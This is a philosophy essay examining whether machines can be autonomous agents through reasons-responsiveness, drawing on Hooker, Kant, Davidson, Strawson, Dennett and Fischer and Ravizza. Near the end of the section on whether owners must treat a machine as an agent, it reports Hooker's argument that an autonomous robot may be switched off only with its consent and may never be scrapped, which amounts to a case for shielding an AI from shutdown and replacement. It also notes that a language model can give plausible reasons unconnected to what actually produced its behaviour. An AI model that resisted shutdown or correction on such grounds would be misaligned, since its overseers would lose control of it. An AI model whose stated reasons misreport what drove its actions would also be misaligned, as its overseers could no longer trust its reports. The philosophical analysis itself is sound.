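# Reasons-Responsiveness as a Test of Agency: Can a Machine Be Autonomous Without Human Traits?

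## Behaviour, action and the two meanings of autonomy

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons and to change what one does because of them. Many philosophers use it to distinguish agents, which act, from things that only move or react. An ethical tradition going back to Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century makes this capacity the core of agency, and some of its followers apply the idea to machines. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argued that an artificial system could be an autonomous agent without feelings or any other human trait. Hooker and Kim (2019) developed the argument in a second paper with the same title.

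Hooker's main example is an imaginary household robot. One day it leaves the dishes unwashed, and its owner asks why. The robot replies that its joints are starting to rust and that it believes washing dishes will make the problem worse. It says its mechanic found the rust during a regular check-up and advised it to stay away from water until someone could apply a rustproof coating. The owner knows the robot's programming thoroughly and could, given enough time and computing power, work out what it will do in any situation. The question is whether the robot acted or merely behaved.

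Behaviour is anything a body or a machine does, with or without a reason, such as a hiccup. An action is behaviour that can be explained by the agent's reasons as well as by its causes. Hooker's example is a man who holds his breath to stop his hiccups. Nerves and muscles cause him to do it, but he also has a reason: hiccups are annoying, people have often told him that this works, and he may as well try. An agent is a being or system capable of action, so the man is an agent even while he hiccups. A mosquito that bites him is not an agent on this definition, because chemistry and biology explain the bite completely and nobody could reasonably suppose that the insect deliberated about it.

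Agents need not deliberate about every movement. People drive and brush their teeth largely by habit, and Hooker counts this as an exercise of agency as long as they chose when to get behind the wheel or pick up the toothbrush. Likewise, the robot could run through a preprogrammed sequence of arm movements and still be an agent.

The word "reason" also has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons from motivating ones. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, though the embarrassment it will cause somebody may be a stronger reason to keep quiet. A motivating reason is the consideration the agent actually acted on. If a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, that is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce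 it. But a corrupt minister may introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, in which case helping the company is her motivating reason.

An agent can also have a motivating reason when no fact supports it. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity, though she has been faithful. We can explain the killing by citing a third thing, the fact that he believed she was unfaithful. Similarly, if the mechanic mistook a stain for rust, the robot had no such normative reason to avoid the sink, but its motivating reason would be the same. The motivating reason matters most for deciding whether something is an agent. Hooker says an agent's reasons need not be good or convincing, only reasonable to attribute to it and coherent enough to explain what it did.

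So the dirty dishes alone settle nothing. A robot with a flat battery would have left the same plates in the same sink.

### Independence and self-government

Engineers usually mean something else when they call a machine autonomous. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted a formal definition to distinguish a software agent from an ordinary program. Their autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", thereby affecting what it senses later. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Agency and Autonomy*, arranged things in three tiers: objects, agents (objects with goals), and autonomous agents (agents with motivations). They define a motivation as a desire or preference that can lead a system to generate or adopt goals. Hooker and Kim quote the resulting definition from a companion paper, in which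 an autonomous agent's goals are "generated from within rather than adopted from other agents".

Hooker and Kim find the same idea in law and in technical standards. The California statute that authorised rules for testing self-driving cars defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without a human operator's active physical control or monitoring. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and the ethics initiative of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, endorsed that definition. All of these describe what is best called independence, which means operating without human direction.

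The usage is still current. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton list seven capacities that make up agency in varying degrees, including representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning and learning. The seventh is autonomy, which they define as exercising the other six more or less without external control. They have a good practical reason to care about it, since a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every manoeuvre.

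Their list also includes much simpler agents than Hooker's definition does. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny "some title to being an agent" to a sponge larva that swims towards light, or to a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. Both would fail Hooker's test for the same reason the mosquito does. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a vacuum cleaner and still disagree about whether it is an autonomous agent, only because they use the words differently.

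In the philosophical sense, autonomy means governing one's conduct by reasons one can give. Hooker and Kim object that the engineering definitions leave out rationality. They imagine a child who says that 2 + 2 is 5 and boasts that this is his autonomous choice. The child has answered independently, but has misunderstood what autonomy is. They also imagine a caregiver robot that is free to choose how to prepare dinner and puts the owner's cat in the microwave. A vacuum cleaner can also run independently, for weeks in an empty house, without having any reasons to give. A person can lack independence and still have autonomy. A prisoner, for example, lives by a timetable that other people set, but can still govern much of what he does by reasons he can give.

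Both meanings of "autonomy" have a long history. Darwall (2006) recounts in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* that the word at first referred to the political right of states to administer their own affairs. English writers began to apply it to individuals only in the nineteenth century. In one of the earliest examples, from 1803, bank customers keep their "autonomy of conduct" because they can move to a rival bank whenever they like. Autonomy here is close to independence. Coleridge used the word in Kant's sense in 1817.

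Kant defined autonomy of the will as "the property of the will by which it is a law to itself". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) explains that, for Kant, only principles originating in an agent's own reason bind it. Desires, conventions and an authority's commands give the agent reasons only if it takes them to do so. Such an agent must be able to assess any proposed reason critically and be moved by reasons that do not depend on what it already wants. On this account, it matters whether the robot treats its mechanic's advice as evidence about what water does to rusty joints or obeys it because a mechanic gave it.

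Darwall distinguishes four more senses of "autonomy" in present-day ethics. Imagine a woman who turns down a job at an arms company. She shows personal autonomy if she refuses because of the values she cherishes most, such as time with her children. She shows moral autonomy if she refuses because of her own moral convictions, for instance because she thinks the company's business is wrong. She shows rational autonomy if she refuses for what she believes are the weightiest reasons, whatever they are. Agential autonomy requires less than any of these: her refusal must be a genuine action, attributable to her as an agent, and not the result of her acceptance letter getting lost behind a desk. Darwall adds that, for each kind of autonomy, we can distinguish having the capacity from successfully exercising it.

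The first question about a machine is whether it has the capacity for agential autonomy, because if nothing it does is a genuine action, we cannot sensibly ask whether it lives by its deepest values. Rational autonomy matters almost as much, because the claim about machines is that reasons actually govern what they do. Hooker and Kim treat action and autonomous action as the same thing. It is safer to distinguish them at the start, since some philosophers hold that animals and young children act for reasons. A toddler, for example, may reach for a biscuit for a reason she could not put into words.

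The philosophers Philip Pettit and Michael Smith introduced the term "orthonomy", meaning right rule, and recommended it as a better ideal than self-rule. *Autonomy and orthonomy* (2015) defends a compromise in which we keep the ideal of autonomy but recognise that governing oneself depends on the capacity to govern oneself well, which includes responsiveness to reasons. Hooker and Kim describe their conception as somewhat similar to Pettit and Smith's. The resemblance is limited, because on Hooker and Kim's account an agent with coherent but poor reasons still counts as acting, however far it falls short of right rule.

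### Humanity, moral standing and experience

Whether a machine can be autonomous without humanity depends on what "humanity" means. In the ordinary sense, it means belonging to the human species and having its typical traits. A machine lacks this by definition, so the only question is whether that matters. Kant also used the word for the rational capacity to set ends, that is, to choose goals and not just the means to them. An agent without this capacity could not be autonomous in Kant's sense, but the capacity is not defined by species, so whether a machine could have it is an open question. Chai and Railton report that humans still specify most of the goals of present AI systems, which are mostly free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. They add that the general idea of agency does not require goals to come from outside the agent.

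A moral agent is an agent that can act for moral reasons and to which moral requirements apply. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Hooker thinks we would owe it to an autonomous robot, simply because it is an agent, not to lie to it merely for convenience or throw it away when we want a newer model. Whether we must also look after its welfare is a separate question, which he leaves for another occasion, though he doubts that machines as we normally conceive them are enough like sentient living beings for us to have such a duty.

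Legal status is a separate matter. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, points out that a corporation can own property, make contracts and sue, and that an entity's actions can have legal consequences even if it does not meet the demanding conditions of moral agency. If a court held an AI system to a contract, that would not show that the system acts for reasons.

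A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. We can at least imagine a creature that is phenomenally conscious but not sentient, which would experience colours but never enjoy or mind anything.

People now have to make this judgement mostly about language-model agents. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language-model agent uses such a model to choose steps and carry them out with tools, for example by searching the web or running code. Hooker's robot was a thought experiment in 2018, but language models now routinely hold conversations about their reasons, which is most of what the robot does in the story.

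### The thesis and the questions it raises

Hooker states the thesis in a few words: agency "requires only reason responsiveness". Hooker and Kim name feelings, sympathy, loyalty and intellectual curiosity among the human traits that an autonomous machine could do without. The thesis makes two claims, that responsiveness to reasons is enough for agency and that nothing specifically human is needed besides. Someone judging a particular system has to find out whether it is responsive to reasons at all before asking whether anything is missing. That gives seven questions:

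1. Can reasons explain the behaviour? Hooker and Kim rely here on the dual standpoint, the view that we can see the same behaviour both as caused and as done for reasons.
2. Does the behaviour change when the reasons change? Once the robot has its rustproof coating, it ought to go back to the sink. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have worked out in detail what this kind of responsiveness consists in.
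3. Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the behaviour? The robot might talk fluently about rust when a software fault had kept it out of the kitchen.
4. Are the reasons coherent, and if they are, does that make the agent ethical, as Hooker and Kim claim?
5. Are the reasons the system's own, or did its makers merely put them there?
6. Does an agent have to be conscious?
7. Does it need emotions, needs of its own, or a body with something at stake? The robot speaks of protecting its joints, but it is unclear whether rust could matter to it in the way that illness matters to an animal.

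## Can the behaviour be explained by reasons?

Hooker's test for action has two parts. The behaviour must have a causal explanation, such as one in terms of nerves or electronic circuits. We must also be able to explain it reasonably as the result of deliberation in which the agent adduced reasons for it, that is, put them forward as a justification. Hooker requires both explanations only "at least potentially", which presumably means that nobody has to have asked the agent for its reasons.

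Every behaviour passes the causal part of the test. The mosquito's bite, the hiccup and the held breath all have causes, and so does everything a robot does. Of the first three, only the held breath also passes the second part. One behaviour that clearly passes both parts is enough to make something an agent, so a robot that slips on a wet floor has not acted but may still be an agent.

The household robot is a harder case, because its owner knows the code and could calculate everything the robot will do. According to Hooker, the owner can still regard the robot as an agent, as long as it is also reasonable to explain its behaviour by its reasons. So someone judging a system should not count a complete technical account of it as evidence against agency, or the lack of one as evidence in favour. Nobody can predict a roulette wheel, for example, but it has no reasons for where the ball lands.

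Hooker and Kim illustrate the difference between a reason and a cause with a driver who avoids a bridge because he once had a serious accident there. If he can explain that crossing it makes him nervous and that he dislikes feeling nervous, then avoiding it is an action, even if the bridge is as safe as any other route. If he can offer no reason, his memory of the accident is merely a cause of his behaviour. They say the output of a robot's neural network is likewise a cause of what the robot does, not a reason for it. For example, a self-driving car whose network outputs "brake" has not yet given a reason for braking.

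### Reasons and causes

Hooker traces the connection between action and reasons back to Kant and perhaps to Aristotle, but its modern form comes from G. E. M. Anscombe and Donald Davidson. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. A man sawing a plank may answer that he is making a table, but a man who jumped when a door slammed can only tell us what startled him, which is a cause. A person can also reject the question by saying that he did not know he was doing the thing.

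On Anscombe's account, whether behaviour can be explained by reasons depends on how we describe it. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to Smith, so he can say why he is sawing but not why he is sawing Smith's plank. Similarly, a robot that clatters the dishes and wakes a baby may have a reason for washing up but none for waking the baby. Anscombe is also more lenient than Hooker and Kim. She thought that someone who answers "for no particular reason" has accepted the question "Why?", just as someone who answers "none" has accepted the question of how much money is in their pocket. A woman who doodles during a phone call for no particular reason is therefore acting. Hooker and Kim would have to say that she is not, unless she could offer a reason, such as that she enjoys it.

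Davidson objected that matching an action to a reason is not enough to explain it, because the person may have acted for a different reason. Suppose a woman wants a warmer room and also wants to shut out traffic noise, but closes the window only because of the noise. Both reasons make sense of what she did, so something else has to make the noise her reason. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that the reason she acted on consists of the desire and the belief that caused her to act.

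Davidson later showed that causation is not enough either. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. The same desire and belief that would have given him a reason to let go caused him to let go, but he did not do it on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The reasons have to cause the behaviour in the right way, and he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

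The same thing could happen in a machine. Suppose the household robot calculates that washing the dishes will rust its joints, and the calculation overloads its processor and makes it freeze in the hall. The robot has a reason to stay away from the sink, and it does stay away, but not for that reason.

Hooker and Kim cite Davidson in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018) but disagree with him. They hold that an agent's reasons are "not psychological causes or motivations" but conditions that the agent regards as sufficient for acting. This easily explains why the climber did not let go for a reason, since he never concluded that he had sufficient reason to do so. But in the case of the window, they can't use Davidson's answer that causation makes the traffic the woman's reason. They need something else to make it her reason, and what she says about it may be mistaken or made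 up.

### Two standpoints on the same behaviour

Hooker gives action a second kind of explanation to address an old problem, the apparent conflict between freedom and determinism. Determinism is the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. McGinn, in *Two Concepts of Freedom*, describes two opposing positions that both seem right. One is that a free action is one that accords with the agent's desires and that nobody forces on the agent, which is compatible with determinism. The other is that a free agent must be able to do otherwise, which determinism rules out. Philosophers who think we can be free even if determinism is true are called compatibilists.

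The problem is easy to see in a robot whose owner can calculate its every move, but it applies to people too. One reply, which Hooker associates with Hume, is that an action is free if reasoning caused it. Hooker objects that the reasoning has its own causes, so it is as determined as anything else. He mentions experiments in which a brain scanner detected changes a few seconds before people decided on an action such as moving a finger. If those changes determine the action, the feeling of deciding seems to come too late to affect it.

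In *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant (1785) argued that a rational being that is deciding what to do must regard its own reason, and not some outside impulse, as determining its decision. A juror who believed that a drug was dictating her verdict, for example, could not regard the verdict as her own judgement of the evidence. A rational being therefore has to act "under the idea of freedom". Kant thought this was enough for practical purposes, because whatever laws would bind a being that was really free also bind a being that cannot act without assuming that it is free. He therefore did not have to prove that anybody is in fact free.

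Kant also argued that a free will cannot be lawless, because the will is a kind of cause and causes work according to laws. A free will cannot take its law from outside, so it must give a law to itself. This is what he meant by autonomy, and he identified this law with the principle of morality. He then noticed what looked like a circle. We assume we are free so that we can think of ourselves as subject to moral laws, and we think moral laws bind us because we have assumed we are free.

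Kant's solution was that a human being can consider himself from two standpoints. As part of the world of the senses, he falls under the laws of nature, and desires and impulses cause what he does. As a reasoner, he counts himself as part of an "intelligible world" and falls under laws of reason. Kant saw no contradiction in this, because we think of the person in a different sense from each standpoint. He also warned against claiming to know anything about the intelligible world. It is "only a standpoint that reason sees itself as having to take" in order to think of itself as practical, that is, as able to decide what to do. Hooker builds on this remark but drops the metaphysics, which he admits sounds eerie today. Sticker (2014) argues that people with no philosophical training take up the reasoner's standpoint whenever they reason under the idea of freedom.

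In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson drew a related distinction between two attitudes towards other people. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt much more. Resentment, gratitude and indignation belong to the participant attitude, which we take in ordinary dealings with people. When we take the objective attitude, we regard somebody as someone to manage, treat or cure. We stop resenting people when we learn that they did not know what they were doing, and we take a more objective attitude to those who are not fully responsible because of how they are, such as small children. Even if determinism is true, it does not show that everybody is always ignorant of what they are doing or is like a small child, so Strawson concluded that it gives us no reason to abandon the participant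 attitude. He also doubted that we could.

Thomas Nagel was less comfortable with the two standpoints. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he argued that when we look at the world objectively, actions seem to vanish among nerve impulses and muscle movements, yet we cannot stop thinking of ourselves as choosing between real alternatives. He did not believe anyone had reconciled the two.

*The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard, 1996) describes the same contrast within a single choice. From outside, it may look as if a person's strongest desire simply wins. To the person deliberating, it seems that she herself, as something over and above all her desires, chooses which one to act on. Korsgaard thinks this comes from the reflective structure of the human mind. We can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is really a reason to act, and while we are asking, we cannot simply go along with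 it. She adds that this is a fact about what it is like to be reflectively conscious and does not prove that there is a metaphysical self.

Bilgrami, in *The Wider Significance of Naturalism*, starts from the observation, sometimes credited to Spinoza, that nobody can intend to do something and at the same time predict that she will do it. A smoker who predicts that she will have lit a cigarette by lunchtime is looking at her own habits as a friend or a doctor might. When she asks herself whether she ought to smoke, she is deciding rather than observing herself, and she can't do both at once. Hooker says something similar about the brain scanner. If a man watches a readout that shows when he is about to move his finger, he may be unable to choose freely to move it, but only because knowing in advance interferes with his deliberation. This doesn't show that he wasn't deliberating when he wasn't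 watching.

In *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, Bilgrami (2010) also distinguishes two senses of "desire". A desire to smoke may be an urge, which is a disposition to behave in a certain way, or a commitment, which is the thought that one ought to smoke. If someone never reached for a cigarette even in suitable conditions, we would doubt that she had the urge. But people can repeatedly fail to live up to a commitment and still have it, as long as they try to do better. This suggests checking whether a robot that leaves a plate dirty only behaves differently the next time, or whether it treats the dirty plate as a failure to do what it had reason to do and tries to put it right.

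### What the two standpoints leave unsolved

Dana Nelkin criticised theories of this kind in "Two Standpoints and the Belief in Freedom" (2000). According to Hooker, her objection is that they fail to resolve the conflict between freedom and determinism. The same person takes up both standpoints. Suppose a scientist believes in the laboratory that she can only ever do one thing, but believes when deciding whether to take a job that she really could either accept or refuse it. These beliefs contradict each other, and switching between them during the day does not make them consistent. We could avoid the contradiction by saying that she only has to act as if she were free, but then we would no longer be claiming that she is free.

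Another problem is the "disappearing agent" objection. If we look closely at what happens when a man holds his breath, we find nerve signals, muscle contractions and their effects, and it is hard to find anyone doing anything. Hooker, who cites Nagel's book for both this objection and the dual standpoint, takes it as a criticism of theories that define action by its causes. He replies that action has a second kind of explanation besides the causal one, and that the agent appears in that second explanation. This is a fair answer to someone who expected to find the agent as an extra part in the mechanism. However, it does not tell us which mechanisms have an agent, and a thermostat also consists only of parts that affect other parts.

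In 2018 Hooker wrote that his theory resolves the problem of determinism, "or rather sidesteps it", well enough for ethics, which needs only a clear criterion for distinguishing action from mere behaviour and agents from everything else. A year later, Hooker and Kim conceded that a dual standpoint theory may not fully resolve the problem. They did not argue for the theory in full, and invited readers to judge it by its results. Hooker also accepts that agents may not be responsible for what they do, if responsibility means they could have done otherwise. He would give up that notion and ask instead which incentives, upbringing or repairs lead to better behaviour.

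This is reasonable if we only want a way to classify things. An engineer can decide whether a system is an agent without first settling the question of free will, and determinism applies equally to humans, so it cannot count against machines in particular. But Hooker loses the support of some philosophers who would otherwise be on his side. Strawson explained freedom through practices such as blaming and resenting, and Bilgrami, following him, understands agency as accountable human action. Hooker cites Bilgrami's book as a source for the dual standpoint, but the book's argument for agency rests on responsibility, so he cannot use that argument after giving up on responsibility.

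### Deliberators and observers

Hooker's test differs more seriously from the tradition behind it in that an observer applies the test to something else, whereas Kant and Korsgaard describe a standpoint that a deliberator takes on itself. The owner asks the robot about the dishes and considers whether its answers reasonably explain what it did. This doesn't show whether the robot ever takes up a standpoint of its own on what to do.

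Kant says that we must ascribe the idea of freedom to every rational being that has a will, not only to ourselves or other humans. This suits Hooker because it doesn't depend on species. But Kant is talking about beings that we already take to have a will, and whether a robot has one is what we are trying to find out. A person knows that she deliberates because she does it. When she assumes that other people deliberate too, she can rely on their having brains like hers as well as behaving like her, whereas with a robot she has only its behaviour to go on.

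In 1991, Covrigaru and Lindsay suggested that autonomy is something humans perceive in systems with certain kinds of goal-directed behaviour, rather than a real property of those systems. Hooker and Kim object that if autonomy is an illusion, it is unclear how free choice and ethics are possible. Yet their own test also depends on what an observer can reasonably attribute to a system. To avoid their objection, they have to say that the attribution is correct only if the system really adduced the reasons attributed to it.

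We can read the test in a weaker or a stronger way. On the weaker reading, a system passes if reasons make good sense of its behaviour. On the stronger reading, it must actually have weighed those reasons and acted on them. Hooker's mosquito suggests that he has the stronger reading in mind. "It wanted blood and found an arm" makes good sense of the bite, but it is unreasonable to suppose that the insect had any such thought. With the robot, however, he asks only that its owner can routinely carry on conversations like the one about rust, and this evidence would fit either reading. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the weaker kind of explanation in August 2026, when it explained the conduct of a group of AI agents by their apparent reasons.

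Daniel Dennett's work shows how easily a system can pass the test on its weaker reading. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its chips or the design of its program, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. It works even for a thermostat, which we can describe as wanting the room to be at twenty degrees and believing that it is colder. Dennett accepted that a thermostat has beliefs, though very few and very crude ones. He held that if the strategy reliably predicts what something will do, there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs.

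Hooker's test is stricter, because the system must be able to supply the reasons itself, and a thermostat cannot. He also disagrees with Dennett's later work on freedom, which he reads as making a machine a candidate for agency only when its behaviour is too complex for us to explain mechanistically. Hooker's robot can be an agent even to someone who understands it completely. The intentional stance is closer to his position here. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, and argued that they would still miss a real pattern in our behaviour if they did not see us as having beliefs and desires.

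Requiring a system to give reasons is a weaker test of agency than it seems. An engineer could connect the chess computer to a second program that looks at each move and writes a plausible justification for it. The combined system could answer every "Why?", even though the second program had no influence on the moves. An observer who heard only the answers could not tell this system from one that deliberated.

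Strawson's participant attitude offers a way to narrow the gap, because it is a standpoint that we take on others. An owner who asks the robot for its reasons is treating it as something that can answer for itself, rather than observing it as a scientist would. Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, sets out Darwall's account of what we presuppose when we address a demand to somebody as a reason. We assume that the person can acknowledge its force and freely impose it on himself, rather than obey merely out of fear of us. But these presuppositions can be false, since people also address demands to machines that cannot respond to reasons, such as printers.

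A system that passes Hooker's test is therefore a candidate for agency. Before concluding that it is an agent, the owner has to find out whether its behaviour changes appropriately when the reasons change, and whether the reasons it states are the ones that produced the behaviour.

### Animals and small children

The test gives odd results for animals and small children. A dog sees somebody put a ball behind the sofa and later goes there to fetch it. We naturally say the dog went there because the ball was there, but the dog cannot tell us so. A two-year-old who drags a chair to the cupboard to reach the biscuits can say little more. If adducing a reason means stating it, neither of them acts, and both belong in the same category as the mosquito. That is hard to believe, because the child has chosen a means to an end and would have left the chair alone if the biscuits had been on the floor.

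Korsgaard separates animals from human adults for a different reason. She thinks a lower animal is conscious but does not attend to its own perceptions and desires, so it never has to ask whether a desire is a reason. In her words, "its desires are its will". On this account, the dog pursues the ball without governing itself by reasons. A human adult cannot be like the dog, even if she gives in to every whim, because she would then be treating the desire of the moment as a reason. Anscombe granted animals more than Korsgaard does, since she thought a cat stalking a bird can have an intention even though it has no way of expressing one.

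Some of Hooker's own remarks also point to a more generous test. He says that people can be exasperatingly inscrutable and that we spend a lifetime learning to guess why they do what they do. If we can read a silent man's motives from his behaviour, we can do the same with a dog, at least to some extent. It is best to treat giving reasons as evidence of agency, not a requirement for it. It remains a requirement for autonomy, which means governing one's conduct by reasons one can give. The dog and the two-year-old can then count as acting without being autonomous. There may be no sharp point at which a child becomes autonomous. Strawson noted that parents cannot take either of his attitudes towards a young child in its pure form, and move gradually from one to the other as the child grows up.

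A dog shows plenty of purposeful behaviour but has no words to explain it, whereas a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any behaviour, including behaviour it had nothing to do with. Its stated reasons are therefore weak evidence by themselves, and someone judging a language-model agent should give more weight to what it does over a whole task.

### Must we treat it as an agent?

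If a system passes the test, we may regard it as an agent, but we are not required to. The robot's owner could say that it is cleverly programmed to talk about its behaviour, and that she is happy to play along while knowing it is really only a machine. Hooker and Kim did not always treat machines as agents. In their 2018 paper on rules for machines, they regarded the human programmer as the agent and asked which rules the programmer could ethically put into the machine.

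Hooker takes the owner's reply seriously because people have also chosen, at various times, not to regard humans of another race or religion as moral agents, although those humans plainly acted for reasons. Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that this is irrational. In outline, his argument is that anyone who acts must claim the freedom and well-being she needs to act. She makes this claim simply because she is an agent with purposes, so consistency requires her to accept the same claim from every other such agent. Gewirth stated his argument for agents in general, but Hooker is not certain that it is valid beyond humans.

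Hooker therefore proposes, more modestly, that if we choose to interact with machines as though they were agents, and if it is rational to explain their behaviour by reasons, then we are committed to regarding them as agents. He assumes that we will choose to interact with them this way. Korsgaard's commentary on Darwall lends his proposal some support. She is tempted to say that we commit ourselves to treating others as equals whenever we talk to them expecting them to understand, rather than as we might chatter to a pet. An owner who asks a robot for its reasons, argues with it and expects it to change its mind is talking to it with that expectation.

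Even so, the owner can avoid this commitment. A chess player can consistently treat the computer as wanting to protect its queen without thinking that she owes it anything, because she uses the idea only to predict its moves. The robot's owner could say the same. She could also avoid the commitment by never speaking to the robot, but that would be a strange way to escape a duty based on what the robot is, since nobody can escape their duties to a stranger by refusing to talk to him. If we have duties to artificial agents, it must be because they are agents, and how we talk to them cannot make them agents.

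Hooker argues that we must respect the autonomy of any agent, human or not, which would place demanding duties on a robot's owner. Suppose she overrides the robot's choices for certain reasons. The robot could conceivably have the same reasons for overriding hers, and reasons that justify an act for one agent justify it for every agent who has them. She would therefore be endorsing interference with her own choices, which Hooker regards as a contradiction. On this basis, she may not lock a well-behaved robot in a closet against its will when she goes on holiday. If it does nothing but destroy the furniture whenever she is away, she may lock it up, because she is not preventing it from doing anything ethical. If it also does housework, she should install a fix that stops only the destruction. She may switch it off for repairs if it consents, much as people consent to surgery. Hooker thinks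 a fully autonomous robot would consent, since it may be unable to carry out its duties otherwise.

An owner may not scrap an autonomous robot, even when it is obsolete. Hooker compares scrapping it to murder, which is inconsistent with every plan an agent has. If the robot is faulty but acts ethically some of the time, she has to mend it. He recognises that this could leave us with a growing population of old machines that nobody may get rid of, and suggests that we might build mortality into them, although a machine clever enough to be autonomous might also be able to replace its own worn-out parts. These duties make it serious to misjudge whether a machine is an agent. An owner who takes a mere program for an agent could end up keeping many appliances because she thinks she may never throw them away, while the opposite mistake could lead her to kill an agent when she buys a new model.

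## Does the behaviour change when the reasons change?

Once the household robot has its rustproof coating, it no longer has the reason it gave for avoiding the sink. If it still won't wash up, and has no new reason, we should doubt that rust ever had much to do with its refusal. We can test whether the robot's behaviour depends on its reasons by changing them and watching what it does. It is difficult to say how often the behaviour has to change, and in which cases, for the robot to count as responsive to reasons.

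In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza gave the most influential account of reasons-responsiveness. They wanted to know when people are morally responsible for what they do, so some of their conditions are stricter than a test of agency needs. But they also had to say exactly what it means to respond to reasons, and that part of their work applies to machines too.

### From alternatives to mechanisms

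Many philosophers have thought that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published the kind of counterexample now named after him. Fischer's article *Responsibility and Failure* contains a simple one. Jones saves a child by his own choice. If he had been inclined not to, something would have made him choose to save the child anyway. He could not have avoided saving the child, but he still seems to deserve the credit. Fischer's 1982 article *Responsibility and Control* explains why: the factors that would have stopped the agent from doing anything else "played no role whatever" in what he actually decided and did.

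Critics reply that Jones did have a very small alternative, since he could have shown the sign that would have triggered the intervention, such as a blush or a furrowed brow. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, asks us to imagine someone who is not responsible because he has no alternatives, and then to suppose that he could have blushed involuntarily. It is hard to believe that this could make him responsible. Fischer admits that the argument is not decisive, but says we can't expect a decisive one on this subject.

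Fischer and Ravizza's *Precis of Responsibility and Control* (2000) distinguishes regulative control, which involves alternative possibilities, from guidance control, which does not. In their example, Jones has only guidance control over saving the child, and they think this is enough for responsibility.

It is not obvious how someone like Jones can respond to reasons. If a lifeguard had already reached the child and Jones would only get in the way, he would have had an excellent reason to stay out, but the intervention would still have made him go in. Fischer and Ravizza therefore ask whether the mechanism, the process that actually produced the behaviour, responds to reasons, rather than how Jones would have behaved with the intervention in place. In Jones's case the mechanism was his ordinary deliberation, which would have responded to the lifeguard if nothing had interfered.

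The same distinction matters for machines with safeguards. Imagine that a bank has reached its daily lending limit, so a separate program will block any loan its decision system tries to approve. The decision system refuses an application because the applicant is bankrupt, so the blocking program has no approval to block. If we tested the two programs together that day, we would see only refusals and might conclude that they ignore reasons. We would have to test the decision system without the block to find out whether its refusal came from a process that responds to reasons.

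### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

Responding to a reason takes two capacities. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to act on them once recognised. A man who drinks milk without noticing that it has gone off has failed to recognise a reason not to drink it. If he notices and drinks it anyway out of laziness, he has failed to act on that reason.

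A mechanism is strongly responsive if, whenever it operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises that reason and therefore chooses to do otherwise and does so. Fischer and Ravizza think this is too strict a requirement for moral responsibility. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper on their theory, gives the example of a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and could resist the temptation, but steals anyway. His deliberation is not strongly responsive, because he recognises a sufficient reason not to steal but does not act on it. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, weakness of will would always be an excuse.

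Weak responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason and acts on it. This requirement is too weak. The same paper describes a shoplifter who could resist stealing only if a teenager were reading a certain novel in the café next door. He meets the definition, but we would hardly say that he controls his stealing.

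Adding more cases does not solve the problem. McKenna, another philosopher who writes on free will, discusses Edwina, who helps a man called Edward. Suppose she would have refused only if he had been wearing a Yankees hat, singing a Beatles song or smelling of garlic. She would then respond to three reasons for refusing instead of one, but the pattern would be just as perverse.

Moderate responsiveness lies between strong and weak, and it sets a stricter standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) says that the mechanism must be regularly receptive to reasons, some of which are moral, and at least weakly reactive to reasons, which need not be moral. Receptivity is regular when the cases in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason form an understandable pattern. In the paper's example, you buy a concert ticket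 for $50. If you would have recognised that $5 million was too much, you are receptive to at least one reason not to buy it. But if you would not have recognised that $6 million was also too much, something is wrong with the way you recognise reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza suggest checking the pattern with an imaginary interview. A third party asks the agent about actual and hypothetical situations and tries to make sense of the answers, given the agent's preferences, values and beliefs. The pattern must also have some basis in reality, so a man whose answers all follow from the belief that he is made of glass would fail.

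| Grade | Recognising sufficient reasons | Acting on them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | In every case where the mechanism operates | In every such case |
| Weak | In at least one case | In at least one case, for that reason |
| Moderate | In an understandable pattern of cases, including some moral reasons | In at least one case, for that reason |

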